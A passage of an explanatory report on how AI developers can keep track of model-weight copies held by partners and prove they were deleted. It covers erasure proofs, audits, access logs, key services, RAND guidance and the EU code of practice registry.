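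The obvious compromises do not help the developer much. If an officer could extend a key in an emergency, the military could keep extending it. An independent custodian could hold spare keys and release them under agreed rules, but the Pentagon would probably not let an outsider decide whether its systems worked in wartime. For most military copies, the developer will have to either deliver a model it cannot disable or not deliver it.

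### Proving that one copy is gone

A developer can get good evidence that a partner has erased a particular copy. The partner can overwrite the drive, shred it or destroy its encryption key while the developer's staff watch.

The computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to check that a device has erased its data without trusting the device. The tester sends enough random data to fill the device's memory and then checks that the device still has it. If the device has stored all the new data, it has no room left for the old. For a server with 30 terabytes of storage, sending the data over a link of 400 gigabits per second would take about ten minutes, though writing it to the drives would probably take longer.

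The test works only if the tester knows how much storage the device has and can stop it from getting help from another machine. An engineer who had copied the model to a second drive beforehand would pass. Frontier weights fit on one ordinary drive, so hiding a copy would take little money or space.

### Why nobody can prove that no other copy exists

Making an exact copy leaves no mark on the original, and examining one machine does not reveal what is on another. A partner can prove that it has a model by running it, but it cannot prove in the same way that it has no copy. Cryptography can show that a particular model produced a given answer, although *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, notes that such proofs slow the model by several orders of magnitude.

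The ordinary kinds of evidence can't rule out a copy that nobody has disclosed or found. A certificate of destruction covers only what the person signing it knows about. An auditor can confirm that the weights are missing from the systems the partner discloses, and can look for signs of undisclosed systems, such as storage bills that don't match the inventory, but the findings apply only to the places searched.

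Access logs are more useful because they may reveal a forgotten copy. If a log shows that an employee downloaded two terabytes in March, the auditor knows whom to ask. But a log records only activity on the system that keeps it. It would not show a drive that a technician removed from a server, or anything that happened before the partner turned logging on. An administrator may also be able to edit the log. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that badly configured systems can create extra copies of weights that nobody monitors, and those copies are the least likely to appear in a log.

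The best evidence would come from the key service, because it can record every release of a key. Suppose it recorded releasing a model's key to 40 machines, all running approved software that could not export the weights. If all 40 have since shut down and the developer has destroyed the key, no readable copy should remain at the partner, so the developer would not have to search the partner's disks for leftover files.

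That conclusion holds only if the partner never had readable files, the hardware withstood attack, and nobody leaked the key. Even so, the developer is in a much better position than if it had only a signature. Only a developer that used encrypted delivery from the start can be in that position, because one that starts only after a dispute cannot reconstruct the missing history.

### Keeping track of copies from the start

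Security guidance has focused on keeping fewer copies and knowing where they are. In 2024 RAND recommended that developers centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring, and reduce the number of people with access. The advice was mainly about theft, but following it would also make deletion easier because the developer would have fewer places to search.

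Commercial deployment has since increased the number of copies, because each cloud region that sells a model and each customer site that runs one adds at least one. RAND later extended its framework to research insights, and thought most frontier developers might already be taking many of the basic precautions. Centralising weights within a developer's own company does not reduce the number of copies outside it.

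The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to keep a secure internal registry of all the devices and locations where their unreleased weights are stored, and to set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed, while Meta declined.

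On a natural reading, "all devices and locations" includes those of partners. But Anthropic cannot look inside Bedrock's accounts, so AWS would have to supply the entries for them. Amazon signed the code as a developer of its own models, and the code does not clearly require it to list other companies' models. The registry is also internal, so the public cannot see which partners it covers.

A registry is most useful when the developer can check it against records the partner did not write. If AWS reported copies of a model in 12 regions while Anthropic's own key service had released keys in 13, Anthropic would know that the list was missing a region. If AWS also ran the key service, the check would be weaker because both figures would come from AWS.
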